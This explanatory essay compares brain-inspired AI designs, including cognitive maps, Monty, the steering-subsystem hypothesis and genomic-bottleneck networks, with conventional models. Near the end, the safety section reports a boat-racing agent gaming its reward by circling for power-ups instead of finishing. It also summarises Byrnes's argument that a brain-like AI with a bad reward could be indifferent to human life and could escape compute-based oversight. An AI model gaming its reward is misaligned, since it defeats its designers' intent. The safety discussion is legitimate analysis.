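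The best-matched comparison comes from outside Graz. *Mapless mobile robot navigation at the edge using self-supervised cognitive map learners* (Polykretis and Danielescu, 2024) adapts the 2024 method to navigation in a simulated 30-by-30-metre arena and compares it with a deep Q-network, a standard method that learns from rewards how good each action is. Polykretis and Danielescu deliberately made the two systems almost the same size.

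| | Cognitive map | Deep Q-network |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4,608 | 4,874 |
| FLOPs per decision | 9,464 | 9,472 |
| Training steps until performance levelled off | about 20,000 | about 60,000 or 130,000, depending on the reward |

The cognitive map and the Q-network reached the goal about equally well when the Q-network had a simple reward. With a reward designed more carefully for the task, the Q-network stopped closer to the goal. The cognitive map's paths were similar in length to this improved Q-network's only when Polykretis and Danielescu had the map seek out unfamiliar places during training, which made each training step about seven times slower. The map therefore saved training steps and the work of designing a reward, but it did not save computation per decision.

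Because it chose one step at a time, the robot sometimes became trapped by obstacles. It coped with 100 or 200 that had not been there during training, but not always with 300 or 400. In the grid example, suppose the robot is at (0, 0), the goal is at (2, 0), and a wall fills the squares (1, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The robot cannot go right, so it may go up to (0, 1). From there, "down" has the best available score, but it takes the robot back to where it started. To get round the wall, the robot would have to go up again, and that step has a negative score. A planner can escape only if it accepts some steps with poor scores or adds the wall to its map. The network of Stöckl and colleagues could handle dead ends because they were present while its map was still forming.

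### Monty and the cortical column

Monty applies the idea of a map to single objects. It is named after Vernon Mountcastle, the neuroscientist who proposed that the cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit, the *cortical column*. The Thousand Brains Theory, developed by Jeff Hawkins and colleagues, adds that every column learns models of whole objects through movement. Each column stores what it senses in a *reference frame*, a set of coordinates fixed to the object. The next section discusses whether the cortex really repeats one learning module.

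*The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) sets out a plan for AI systems based on this theory, and *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) measures the performance of the first one, Monty. In Monty, a *learning module* plays the role of a column. It receives the location, orientation, curvature and colour of a small patch of an object's surface. To learn the object, the module stores these details at the matching point in the object's reference frame, so a learned mug is a cloud of such points.

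To recognise an object, the module keeps a long list of hypotheses. Each consists of an object, a rotation, a location on the object and a score for the evidence so far. After every movement, the module shifts the location in each hypothesis by the same amount and compares the new patch with the points stored there. Suppose the sensor starts on a smooth curved wall, which fits both a mug and a soup can, then moves a few centimetres sideways onto a handle. The score rises for a mug that has its handle there and falls for the can. A mismatch in shape can lower a score but one in colour can't, because the designers wanted Monty to rely on shape, as people do. The module stops when one hypothesis scores far enough above the rest.

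Several modules can work together by voting. Suppose the first module's leading hypothesis places its patch on the rim of a mug. The module uses the distance between the two sensors to calculate that the second module's patch should be on the handle, and sends this as a vote. The vote strengthens only the second module's hypotheses that place its patch on the handle, not every hypothesis that the object is a mug.

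With more modules voting, Monty needed far fewer movements, but its accuracy stayed about level. Some of the speedup may not come from voting, because the system stopped as soon as any two modules had reached a conclusion, and two out of eight are likely to finish sooner than two out of two. Running the same number of modules without voting would show how much voting adds. A single module can recognise all the objects in the tests, so Monty's accuracy supports using reference frames more than it supports using many columns.

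### Monty against a vision transformer

Leadholm and colleagues trained and tested Monty on 77 household objects in a simulator. Monty usually saw each object from 14 angles during training, and then had to name the object and determine its rotation.

| Test condition | Correct objects | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar rotations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Familiar rotations, with sensor noise | 95.1% | 3° |
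| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New rotations, with sensor noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| The same, with every surface bright blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The researchers compared Monty with a *vision transformer*, which splits an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. They kept Monty's camera in one place so that neither system could look behind an object. After one view of each object, Monty named about 50% correctly, while a transformer trained from scratch named about 30%. After eight views, Monty reached 88%. A transformer first trained on 14 million photographs learned to name the objects about as quickly as Monty, but was much worse at judging their rotation.

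Monty's developers claimed in the Thousand Brains Project's *Major Milestone Alert* that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers". Leadholm and colleagues are more careful in their paper, writing that their main purpose is not to show that Monty is better than other systems.

They estimate that Monty's training took about 528 million times fewer FLOPs than the pretrained transformer's. Nearly all of that difference comes from pretraining, in which the transformer went through the 14 million photographs 90 times. It then went through the 1,078 images of household objects 25 times. If every image takes the same compute to process, this second stage alone used about 11,000 times as much compute as Monty. That is the fairer ratio for someone who downloads a pretrained model. On the same assumption, the transformer trained from scratch used about 34,000 times as much compute as Monty. These reductions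 are still very large, but they come from storing points instead of adjusting a whole network.

Storing points moves some of the computation to recognition, because Monty has to check its observations against every object it has learned. The computation needed to recognize an object therefore grows in proportion to the number of objects learned. With 77 objects, Monty still compared well with the transformers, especially when it could move around the object. Leadholm and colleagues hope to slow this growth by merging models that share parts.

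Separate storage also explains why Monty lost little accuracy on earlier objects when it learned them one at a time, while the pretrained transformer overwrote what it had learned. Although Monty grows with each object, Leadholm and colleagues point out that it had only about 4 million parameters at the end, against the transformer's 86 million. But the transformer had no protection against forgetting. A simple alternative would be to freeze it, store its output for every training image, and give a new image the label of the closest stored output. That system would not overwrite anything either, so comparing it with Monty would better test what reference frames contribute.

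The method does not depend on neuroscience either. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that it is closely related to localisation in robotics, where a robot tracks many possible positions on a map and updates them as it moves. By 2014, other researchers had used this technique to recognise objects in a robot's hand. Monty differs by using small surface patches and combining several modules.

### What the designers supplied

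| System | What it learned | What its designers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive map on abstract graphs | Where each state lies and where each action leads | A distinct code for every state and action, and a list of possible actions |
| Cognitive map on the picture grid | The layout of the grid and the meaning of four actions | The same, with actions that have the same effect everywhere |
| Polykretis and Danielescu's robot | The effects of eight movements | The coordinates of the robot and the goal |
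| Monty | The surface points of each object | The object's name and exact rotation during training, and three-dimensional positions from a simulated depth camera |

The picture grid is the only case in the table where a system discovered the structure of a space by itself and used it to plan moves it had never tried. Polykretis and Danielescu's robot received its coordinates directly, and its network could only stretch or rotate them, so it had the layout of the arena from the start. The four-legged robot also received its own coordinates. Monty received each object's exact rotation while it learned, and each object appeared alone in a simulator. Its designers intend it to learn without such labels eventually, but they did not test this. The transformers received the same names and rotations, so this help weakens the case for using Monty in a real kitchen more than it weakens the comparison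 with the transformers.

The two designs differ in how well they might extend beyond physical space. Many problems can be expressed as graphs, including some with costs and rewards, and Stöckl and colleagues showed that a cognitive map can handle these. Their network cannot solve problems where the whole route has to meet a condition, such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. It also loses its ability to generalise on an abstract graph, because trying an action in one state gives no information about other states. The reusable parts in the 2026 model address this difficulty, so the block-assembly task is the most important of its three tests. However, that task is still spatial, and the researchers chose the blocks.

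According to the Thousand Brains Theory, the brain uses reference frames for everything it knows, including mathematics and society. So far, Monty has demonstrated this only for rigid household objects. Leadholm and colleagues list moving objects, objects made of other objects, and actions that change the world as future work. The Thousand Brains Project's *The Legend of Monty* (2025), a video history of the project, has chapters on compositional models, a robot hackathon and ultrasound. *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026) points out that Monty also does not record the order in which features appear, so it gathers the same evidence whether its sensor crosses a surface from left to right or right to left. Order does not affect the shape of a mug, but a system that ignored it could not tell a melody or a sentence from its reverse.

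## The proposal that the brain's key design lies in its reward circuits

Monty's designers assume that the cortex consists of many copies of one learning module. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone largely agree. They argue that if the cortex is a general-purpose learner, most of what evolution built for the needs of each species must lie elsewhere. They locate it mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which send the rest of the brain rewards and other training signals. If they are right, AI researchers may gain little by copying the anatomy of the cortex and more by studying what the rest of the brain trains it to do.

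### The learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026). The *learning subsystem* includes the cortex, striatum, cerebellum, hippocampus and amygdala, so the division is not simply between the cortex and the rest of the brain. This subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. Its outputs are no more useful than random ones at first and improve only as it learns. The *steering subsystem* consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its circuits are mostly innate and work from birth.

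Byrnes accepts that the learning subsystem has innate learning rules, an innate plan of connections between areas, and settings such as learning rates that differ from place to place. He compares it to an untrained artificial network. The designers have chosen the layers and the training method, but the connection strengths are random, so the network produces useless answers. The steering subsystem can also change with experience. In mice, one hypothalamic circuit makes an animal more aggressive the more fights it has won. But such a circuit may adjust only a single number, whereas a learning algorithm can adjust millions.

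### The argument step by step

The first premise is that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum have to learn everything useful that they do. Byrnes offers four kinds of evidence:

- **Newborns.** He cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond.
- **Uniformity.** Areas of the cortex that handle vision, language and planning have a similar structure. One learning algorithm could do all these jobs if each area learned from different inputs, much as transformers can learn to produce text, images or robot movements.
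- **Random wiring.** The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals in combinations that seem to be random at a small scale. Later cells can use a random combination only by learning what it indicates.
- **Overall fit.** Byrnes has spent years trying to explain facts about the brain and behaviour on the assumption that these regions start out useless. He reports that the explanations have worked well, and this is the biggest source of his confidence, though it rests largely on his own judgement of them.

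The cortex is only approximately uniform. Some parts have three layers and others six or more, and areas also differ in their cells and connections. Byrnes treats these variations as different settings of one algorithm, partly because three-layer cortex changes gradually into six-layer cortex. The evidence for random wiring is strongest in fruit flies, where genetically identical animals have different connections in a comparable structure.

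The second premise is that a learner needs a signal that makes some outcomes better than others. Learning to predict sensory input can give it a model of the world, but not preferences. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a program that learns games from rewards and would make random moves forever if every reward were zero.

The third premise concerns the source of that signal. Marblestone explains in an essay for *Asterisk* magazine that a reward for survival or reproduction would arrive too late to teach an animal much, so evolution had to provide intermediate rewards for things like food, warmth, play and company. The genome also cannot simply attach a reward to the cortical neurons that represent a face, because what the animal learns determines which neurons those will be. The steering subsystem therefore needs its own sensory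 systems, such as the superior colliculus, which can detect motion, faces and threats without the cortex processing them first.

Animals with similar learning subsystems can therefore learn very different things. According to Marblestone, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive one another because their steering subsystems reward different behaviour.

The first premise is the most contested, and the second is hard to dispute. Even if all three are true, the brain's training signals might still be few and simple, so the claim that they contain much of its design needs separate evidence.

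### Cell types in the mouse brain

Neuroscientists once expected the cortex to have the greatest variety of neurons, and one estimated that it might contain as many as 1,000 types. In 2023 several teams published atlases of the whole mouse brain that sorted cells by their active genes. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (2023) sorted about 4 million cells into 5,322 clusters. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (2023) found "remarkably high" diversity in the midbrain, hindbrain and hypothalamus. The cortex and cerebellum contain far more neurons than these regions but fewer types.

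Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, interpret this as the mark of two ways of building a brain. They describe the relationship between the number of neurons N in a region and its number of cell types as a power law:

number of types = a × Nᵇ

In the learning subsystem, b is below 1, and in the steering subsystem it is above 1. For example, if b is 0.2, a region with ten times as many neurons has only 1.6 times as many types, but if b is 1.2, it has 16 times as many. Chen and Macosko argue that the learning subsystem grows by repeating the same units, like an AI model that gains parameters, while the steering subsystem grows by adding new circuits for specific purposes. Swallowing, for instance, requires the brainstem to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing, and an animal cannot safely learn this by trial and error.

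The swallowing example also shows a weakness in the argument. Swallowing is a reflex, and a circuit that controls it does not have to send any training signal to the cortex. The hypothalamus and brainstem could need thousands of cell types to run the body while using only a few to provide rewards. Some of the cell types do serve drives, since stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents can produce thirst, itch or nausea, but the atlases do not show how many.

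In *A molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas*, most of the broader groups of neurons were each concentrated in a single major region. The deep parts of the brain contain many small nuclei, so some of the variety in gene activity there may reflect where a cell developed instead of what it computes.

The result also depends on what researchers count. The atlas with 5,322 clusters sorts the same cells into 1,201, 338 or 34 broader groups. It describes the upper part of the brain as having fewer but "highly divergent" types, so the region with the most types may not have the greatest differences between them. The number of cell types is also weak evidence about wiring. A few kinds of transistor can form very different circuits, and the cortex could likewise have detailed innate connections among a few cell types.

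Chen and Macosko's interpretation is not independent support for Byrnes either. They credit him with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and helping write the paper. Chen also worked on one of the atlases.

Marblestone cites more direct evidence that brains use many training signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, a learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether a note was closer to the tutor's song or further away. The same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a mate. A single reward for survival would not produce such specific and changeable feedback.

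### How a crude detector could train a social concept

Byrnes attributes people's feelings about colleagues and insults to the steering subsystem, even though an innate circuit cannot contain concepts such as "colleague" or "insult". In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he proposes that the brain links such concepts to its innate reactions by learning to predict those reactions.

The innate part can be very crude. In experiments, chicks raised in darkness preferred a stuffed hen to a scrambled one, but not to a duck or even a polecat (Lorenzi and Vallortigara, 2021). They were apparently responding to the arrangement of head and neck that all three animals share.

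Suppose that a baby's brainstem has a similar detector for face-like patterns. A small group of cells in the striatum or amygdala receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict when the detector will fire. In simplified form, the prediction is

p = w₁ × voice + w₂ × room

where "voice" is 1 when the baby hears a parent and "room" is 1 when it sees its bedroom. After each event, each weight w changes by

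0.2 × (d − p) × (its input)

where d is 1 if the detector fires and 0 if it does not. Both weights start at 0.

| Event | Detector (d) | Prediction (p) | Voice weight afterwards | Room weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent talks to the baby in the bedroom | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Bedroom is empty | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Parent talks to the baby in the bedroom | 1 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
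| Bedroom is empty | 0 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| After many repeats | – | – | close to 1 | close to 0 |

The room loses its influence on the prediction because the baby often sees it without a face. When the parent later calls from the kitchen, the prediction is close to 1 even though no face is in view. Byrnes proposes that the prediction can trigger the innate reaction by itself. The steering subsystem then responds to a person's presence, which its own detector could not have recognised.

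If the baby kept learning at that moment, the silent detector would weaken the association again. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem controls when these cells learn, for instance by letting them change only while attention is on what the eyes see. This would also prevent false associations. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about a singer, their attention jumps to the spider first, so they learn to fear spiders and not the singer.

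A chain of such steps could produce more abstract concepts. Marblestone describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in which an infant has an innate sensitivity to one object making another move, which helps it learn to recognise hands. If the infant also has an innate face detector, it can learn which way people are looking, because they tend to look at their hands.

Byrnes is confident about the basic mechanism but much less confident about the specific circuits he proposes for compassion and spite. No one has yet found the signal that would mark the presence of another person, but he suggests tracing the outputs of the brain's innate face detectors to look for it. Machine-learning engineers already train models on labels from crude rules, a technique called weak supervision. Studying the brain could show which crude signals are worth having.

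### Innate structure in the cortex

Face recognition also tests the first premise, since the cortex may not start as blank as Byrnes believes. *Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas* (2018) reports that brain scans of human and macaque infants show cortical regions responding preferentially to faces early in infancy, although fully selective face areas emerge much later. The review discusses three possible causes: the visual cortex may start with a built-in organisation for simple shapes, a subcortical face template may guide it, or infants may look at faces because they enjoy interacting with people.

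The last two fit the proposal well, but the first would give the cortex more innate content than Byrnes's strict version allows. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024) describe a similar split in the evidence. Studies of monkeys suggest that face areas develop only if the animal sees faces, yet newborn babies and newly hatched chicks prefer faces spontaneously. An innate detector that trains a cortical area would explain both findings. Scans of infants a few months old cannot settle the question, because by Byrnes's estimate a three-month-old has already had 4 million waking seconds to learn.

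Many researchers reject the first premise. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules. Others compare the newborn cortex to a network that evolution has partly trained.

Even Byrnes's version allows for priors based on the brain's organisation, because he treats the connections between cortical areas and their different learning rates as innate. He mentions a study that distinguished 180 areas in the human cortex. He doubts that intelligence needs all this detail, since infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage, but he says AI researchers could copy the useful parts from the neuroscience literature.

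### What current AI systems may lack

Marblestone divides AI research into architectures, learning rules and training signals. He thinks researchers have largely mastered the first two but have explored only a small range of training signals. The brain-inspired designs in the earlier sections fit this description. They vary the network's layout and the rules by which it changes, but most learn from a simple measure of error or from rewards that the designers chose.

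Byrnes accepts the same division of the brain but disagrees about what AI lacks. In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, his 2025 essay on the future of AI, he writes that "the cortex is the secret sauce". He thinks its learning algorithm is still undiscovered, and that a general AI might need only a few innate drives, such as curiosity. In his view, the steering subsystem matters mainly because it determines what a system wants. His version therefore implies that researchers need to find the cortex's algorithm, which copying its visible anatomy may not reveal. Only Marblestone's version implies that better training signals would make current AI much more capable.

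The main objection to Marblestone's version is that large language models have succeeded by acquiring most of their abilities from predicting the next token, one of the simplest training signals. Developers then adjust the models with rewards based on people's judgements of their answers. Chen and Macosko see this late adjustment as a weakness, because animals have had many opposing drives from the start. They suggest that AI systems may be hard to align with human intentions because these systems lack a comparably rich set of goals. They did not test this experimentally in their paper. Marblestone concedes that if large language models prove sufficient for general intelligence, Byrnes's theory has little bearing on AI safety.

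HRM-Text provides some evidence that training can matter more than brain-like layout, since its training method contributed more to its scores than its hierarchical network did. But its training objective was even simpler than the usual one, so it doesn't properly test Marblestone's idea. That would require training identical networks on the same data, with and without a set of innate detectors or drives.

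### Byrnes's case for general AI on little hardware

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that an AI using the brain's algorithms could be general and cheap. His main evidence is that all people have essentially the same brain design, which has to fit in a small genome, and that this design has allowed them to invent farming, science and computers without any redesign. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, and that large language models compensate for lacking it with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

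He guesses that a system with human-level ability could train from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card, using 1,000 times less compute than developers used for language models in 2022. His reference point, GPT-4, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train, so his guess implies about 2 × 10²². That is 20 times the training compute of HRM-Text and would cost roughly $30,000 at the same price per FLOP. The guess depends on his views about what the brain computes, which he does not defend in the essay.

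Byrnes also expects little warning before such an AI surpasses people. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, whereas a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Most of the research would therefore come before the system did anything impressive. After that, he expects it to take 0 to 30 person-years of work, and at most about two years, to reach an AI that outperforms people in almost every field. He thinks such an AI will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years.

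No such system exists. Byrnes acknowledges that there are dozens of contradictory theories about the layers of the cortex, and that the simulations based on them are toy models. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* objected that neuroscience is an old field that still hasn't found a core algorithm, so there is little reason to expect one within a decade. Another replied that researchers have only recently been able to afford the necessary computing power.

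Byrnes's answer was that simple ideas can take a long time to find. He compared the problem to the Riemann hypothesis, a question in mathematics that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. Many proofs, he noted, look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. He also does not expect language models to get there first, and thinks they will never, for example, found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

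### Consequences for safety and for limits on compute

Anyone building a brain-like AI would have to decide what it finds rewarding. Chen and Macosko describe a program trained on a boat-racing game that learned to score more by circling to collect power-ups than by finishing the race. Byrnes argues that a much more capable system with a badly chosen reward could be indifferent to whether people live or die, and that no one yet knows how to write a safe reward. He hopes that understanding the circuits behind human compassion will help. He wants this work done before brain-like AI looks promising, because there may be little time afterwards.

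He hopes researchers do not discover the cortex's algorithm until they know how to make it safe. He considers attempts to replace language models with a more powerful approach among the most dangerous work in AI, and he fears that campaigns against large language models will win support for those attempts.

If Byrnes is right, governing AI through compute would be very difficult. Training today's largest models takes huge data centres, which governments can find and monitor. He estimates that if a few widely available chips were enough, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superhuman AI. Monitoring the big data centres would then help only slightly. Governments would instead have to restrict small experiments and published papers, which he thinks they are very unlikely to do.

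Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disagrees about the order of events. He expects early versions of any new approach to be inefficient, so developers would first make them work on large clusters, probably in combination with language models and imitation of human data. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that could automate large parts of AI research. He also interprets AlphaZero differently, estimating that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one at Go took 30 to 300 times more compute.

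Another participant added that evolution works by small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were useful on their own. Byrnes replied that weaker versions of the algorithm might appear only shortly before the finished one and might do nothing language models could not already do. A third participant pointed out that engineers who copy a steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until they add the last piece, even though the engine developed gradually.

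For regulators, the disagreement is about who will build the first dangerous brain-like systems. If Greenblatt is right, those systems will need large clusters, and rules based on compute will apply to them for at least a year or so. If Byrnes is right, a small group could build the first one on hardware that regulators had no reason to notice.

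## How much of the brain's design is inherited, and whether it matters

Byrnes expects general intelligence to come from one learning algorithm, directed by a few innate drives. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, gives inherited wiring a much larger role. In *A critique of pure learning*, a 2019 paper in *Nature Communications*, he argued that animals learn little of what they do because evolution has wired most of it into their brains before birth. He therefore thinks AI researchers who want systems that learn from few examples should study the brain's initial wiring. If he is right, priors based on the brain's organisation could replace a great deal of training, but if general-purpose learning can find the same structure by itself, they mainly save time until computing gets cheaper.

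### What animals can do at birth

Many of Zador's examples are uncontroversial. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), a paper from his laboratory, mentions that spiders can build webs and whales can swim soon after birth. *Adaptive Intelligence* (Mathis, 2024) adds that a horse can stand and walk within a few hours of birth. Some innate behaviour is quite detailed. Even in laboratory cages, one species of deer mouse digs long burrows with an escape tunnel, while a close relative digs short burrows without one.

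Inherited structure may also speed up learning. Mathis describes mice that learned to find a water spout in a maze in about ten tries, about 1,000 times faster than mice learn the two-choice tests common in laboratories. The animals presumably used the same learning rules in both cases, so the difference probably comes from how well each task suits a mouse. But the mice had already explored the maze, so some of their speed came from earlier learning.

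Human abilities are harder to explain by inheritance. The Debrief points out that scientists argue little over whether animals inherit skills such as swimming, but much more over whether people inherit language. Human babies are also helpless. Zador replies that language and abstract reasoning are recent additions to abilities that all animals share, so an AI with the abilities of a mouse would be a solid base for building language and reasoning.

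Mathis compares innate ability to a pretrained model, which also starts a new task with useful features in place. This comparison supports both sides. It explains why animals need so few examples, but it also suggests that training on huge amounts of text could do for a language model what evolution did for animals. The model would then have learned a rich prior instead of receiving one from a designer.

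### Wiring rules instead of a wiring list

The human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each takes one of four forms, which is 2 bits of information. The total is

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits

or about 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to one another. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 37 bits, since 2³⁷ is about 137 billion. A list of the target of every synapse would therefore need

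10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

Specifying each of the brain's connections individually would take about 460 terabytes, about 600,000 times the size of the genome. Even one bit per synapse would take about 17,000 times the genome's capacity, and the genome also has to encode the rest of the body.

The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to list every connection between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table of all possible connections has 91,204 entries, and Shuvaev and colleagues put the worm's genome at about 200 million bits.

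In larger animals, the genome has to hold rules for wiring. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) describes these rules as a compressed form of the wiring diagram. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size, and a slightly longer one might connect only cells with matching surface molecules. However, Shuvaev and colleagues note that such simple rules tend to produce the same module repeatedly. They can build a sheet of similar detectors in the retina, but they cannot directly encode a rat's fear of the smell of a fox.

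We cannot work out from the genome's size how much knowledge its rules contain. Byrnes takes the small genome as a sign that intelligence has a simple core, but 750 megabytes could store 375 million network parameters at 16 bits each, while the layout of a transformer fits in a few pages of code. The genome's capacity for wiring is much less than 750 megabytes, but it could still hold far more than a list of brain regions and the paths between them.

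### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a short set of rules can encode a specific skill. They gave every unit of an ordinary network a label of 0s and 1s. A second, much smaller network represents the genome. It takes the labels of two units and calculates the strength of the connection between them, and it repeats this for every pair. If each label has ten digits, the small network has 20 inputs, however many connections it produces.

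The two networks train in turn. The large one practises its task for several steps, and the small one learns to reproduce the resulting connections as well as it can. The large network then restarts from this imperfect copy, and the cycle repeats. In principle, the researchers want to minimise

J = E + λH

where E is the large network's error before it has practised, H is the size of the small network, and λ sets how much size counts. In practice, they fixed the size and minimised the error.

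The first task was recognising handwritten digits with a network of about 600,000 parameters. The second, CIFAR-10, was sorting small colour photographs into ten categories with a nine-layer network of about 1.4 million parameters. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on both. The table compares the rebuilt network's accuracy before any further training with an ordinary network's accuracy after training.

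| Task | Compression | Rebuilt network before training | Ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Digits | 470-fold | 91% | 98% |
| Digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Photographs | 146-fold | 72% | 89% |
| Photographs | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

At the highest compression, about 600 numbers were enough to specify a network that read most digits correctly without practice.

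As a control, the researchers randomly shuffled the rebuilt connection strengths. Accuracy fell to 10%, so the skill depended on which units were connected to which, and how strongly. The shuffled network still learned much faster than usual, so part of the benefit to later learning came just from having connection strengths of a suitable size.

Compression did not make the photograph network a faster learner. It had a head start, but from any given level of accuracy it improved at the same rate as an ordinary network. A head start can matter a great deal to an animal, however. In the researchers' simple model of survival, the chance p of still being alive changes at each step according to

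p(next) = p(now) × [1 − α(1 − c)]

where c is the share of correct responses and α is the danger of a mistake. Suppose that α is 0.1. An animal that is right 94% of the time has a 94% chance of surviving ten steps, while one that guesses and is right 10% of the time has a 39% chance. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this model does not explain why young mammals are helpless for so long.

### Skills that carry over to new tasks

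A prior is most useful if it helps with tasks it was not made for, and the results on such tasks were mixed. A network rebuilt from the digit rules learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random connections. But a network that started from the rules for photographs learned to read house numbers in one pass through the training images, compared with about 20 from random connections. Copying all the connections of a trained photograph network worked equally well but required transferring 92 times as many numbers.

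Most of the general knowledge was in the early layers. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes, and the direct copy took 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. Early layers detect simple features that many images share, while the last layers are specific to the original categories.

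Compression also discouraged odd solutions in a simulation of a running animal. Ordinary networks often learned to make the animal tumble forward or slide on its back, which earned as much reward as running. The compressed networks made it run normally. Both kinds did badly at first when the researchers raised gravity by 50%, but the compressed networks recovered much sooner because they did not have to unlearn tumbling. The compression in this task was only 4.9-fold. In the video game *BeamRider*, 3,500-fold compression preserved almost all of the trained network's score, but training had only doubled that score.

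These experiments show that a short code can hold a skill, but not that it saves training overall. The large network had to learn each skill before the small one could encode it. Shuvaev and colleagues compare this to Lamarckian evolution, in which parents pass on what they have learned, and call it biologically unrealistic. Encoding the human cortex would also require 100,000-fold to million-fold compression, far more than they achieved. Each set of rules came from a single task, so the results give little evidence about an inherited design for many tasks.

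Shuvaev told Diamond, who wrote the laboratory's announcement, that the method might help a phone run a large language model by unfolding it one layer at a time. This would save storage, but the phone would still have to do the arithmetic for every layer.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), drew a very different conclusion from the history of AI. His short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Chess programs that searched deeply through possible moves overtook programs built on an understanding of the game. The same later happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Built-in knowledge usually helps at first, so researchers keep adding it, but as computers get cheaper it stops helping and gets in the way.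 Sutton wanted researchers to build in only general methods, above all search and learning.

Image recognition offers a direct test of this argument for a prior based on the brain's organisation. *NeuroAI and Beyond*, by Zador and colleagues, traces convolutional networks to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual cortex. In 2020, Google researchers introduced the vision transformer, which mostly lacks the sliding filters of convolutional networks. When they trained it on about a million photographs, it did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size. When they pretrained it on 300 million, it matched or beat them. The brain-like structure helped when data were limited, but more data could replace it. Co4's advantage over an ordinary transformer similarly shrank once both had four layers.

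Defenders of brain-organisation priors can partly answer Sutton by pointing out that his examples mostly concern knowledge about a particular subject, such as good chess positions, whereas a rule like "connect to your neighbours" contains very little knowledge and applies to many subjects. Zador and colleagues add that perceptrons (the earliest learning networks), convolution, reinforcement learning and attention were new ideas that did not come from enlarging older systems. This is compatible with Sutton's argument, because those ideas spread partly by making good use of more data and computation. A brain-inspired design would also have to make good use of them, but most of the designs in the earlier sections have been tested at only one or two small sizes.

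The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* makes a related case based on hardware. It argues that digital computers allow a richer range of mathematical operations than biological networks do, and that AI can advance at the pace of computer chips while neuroscience moves slowly. The first point is weaker because the article's example of a richer operation is the gating in an LSTM, and O'Reilly and Frank's model of the basal ganglia updates its memory by nearly the same rule.

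### A scaled-up primate brain

The human brain seems to support scaling, because in number of neurons it looks like an ordinary primate brain made larger. In 2009 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues reported that it has about 86 billion neurons, close to what they expected for a primate brain of that size. They dissolved brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei and counted the nuclei in samples of it. About 19% of the neurons were in the cortex, a similar share to that in other primates, even though the human cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass.

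A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another rodent species' brain is about 35 times heavier, because the cells themselves are larger. In primates, the same increase in neurons makes the brain only about 11 times heavier. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. Primates could evolve large brains without such a steep increase in weight because their brains were already built in a way that scales well. The layout of transformers also scales well, which lets developers keep improving them by adding parameters and data.

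Total neuron counts also predict ability poorly across distantly related species. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but around 98% of them are in its cerebellum, so the location of neurons evidently matters. Counting only cortical neurons does not give a simple ranking either. A 2014 study counted about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale, more than twice the human figure.

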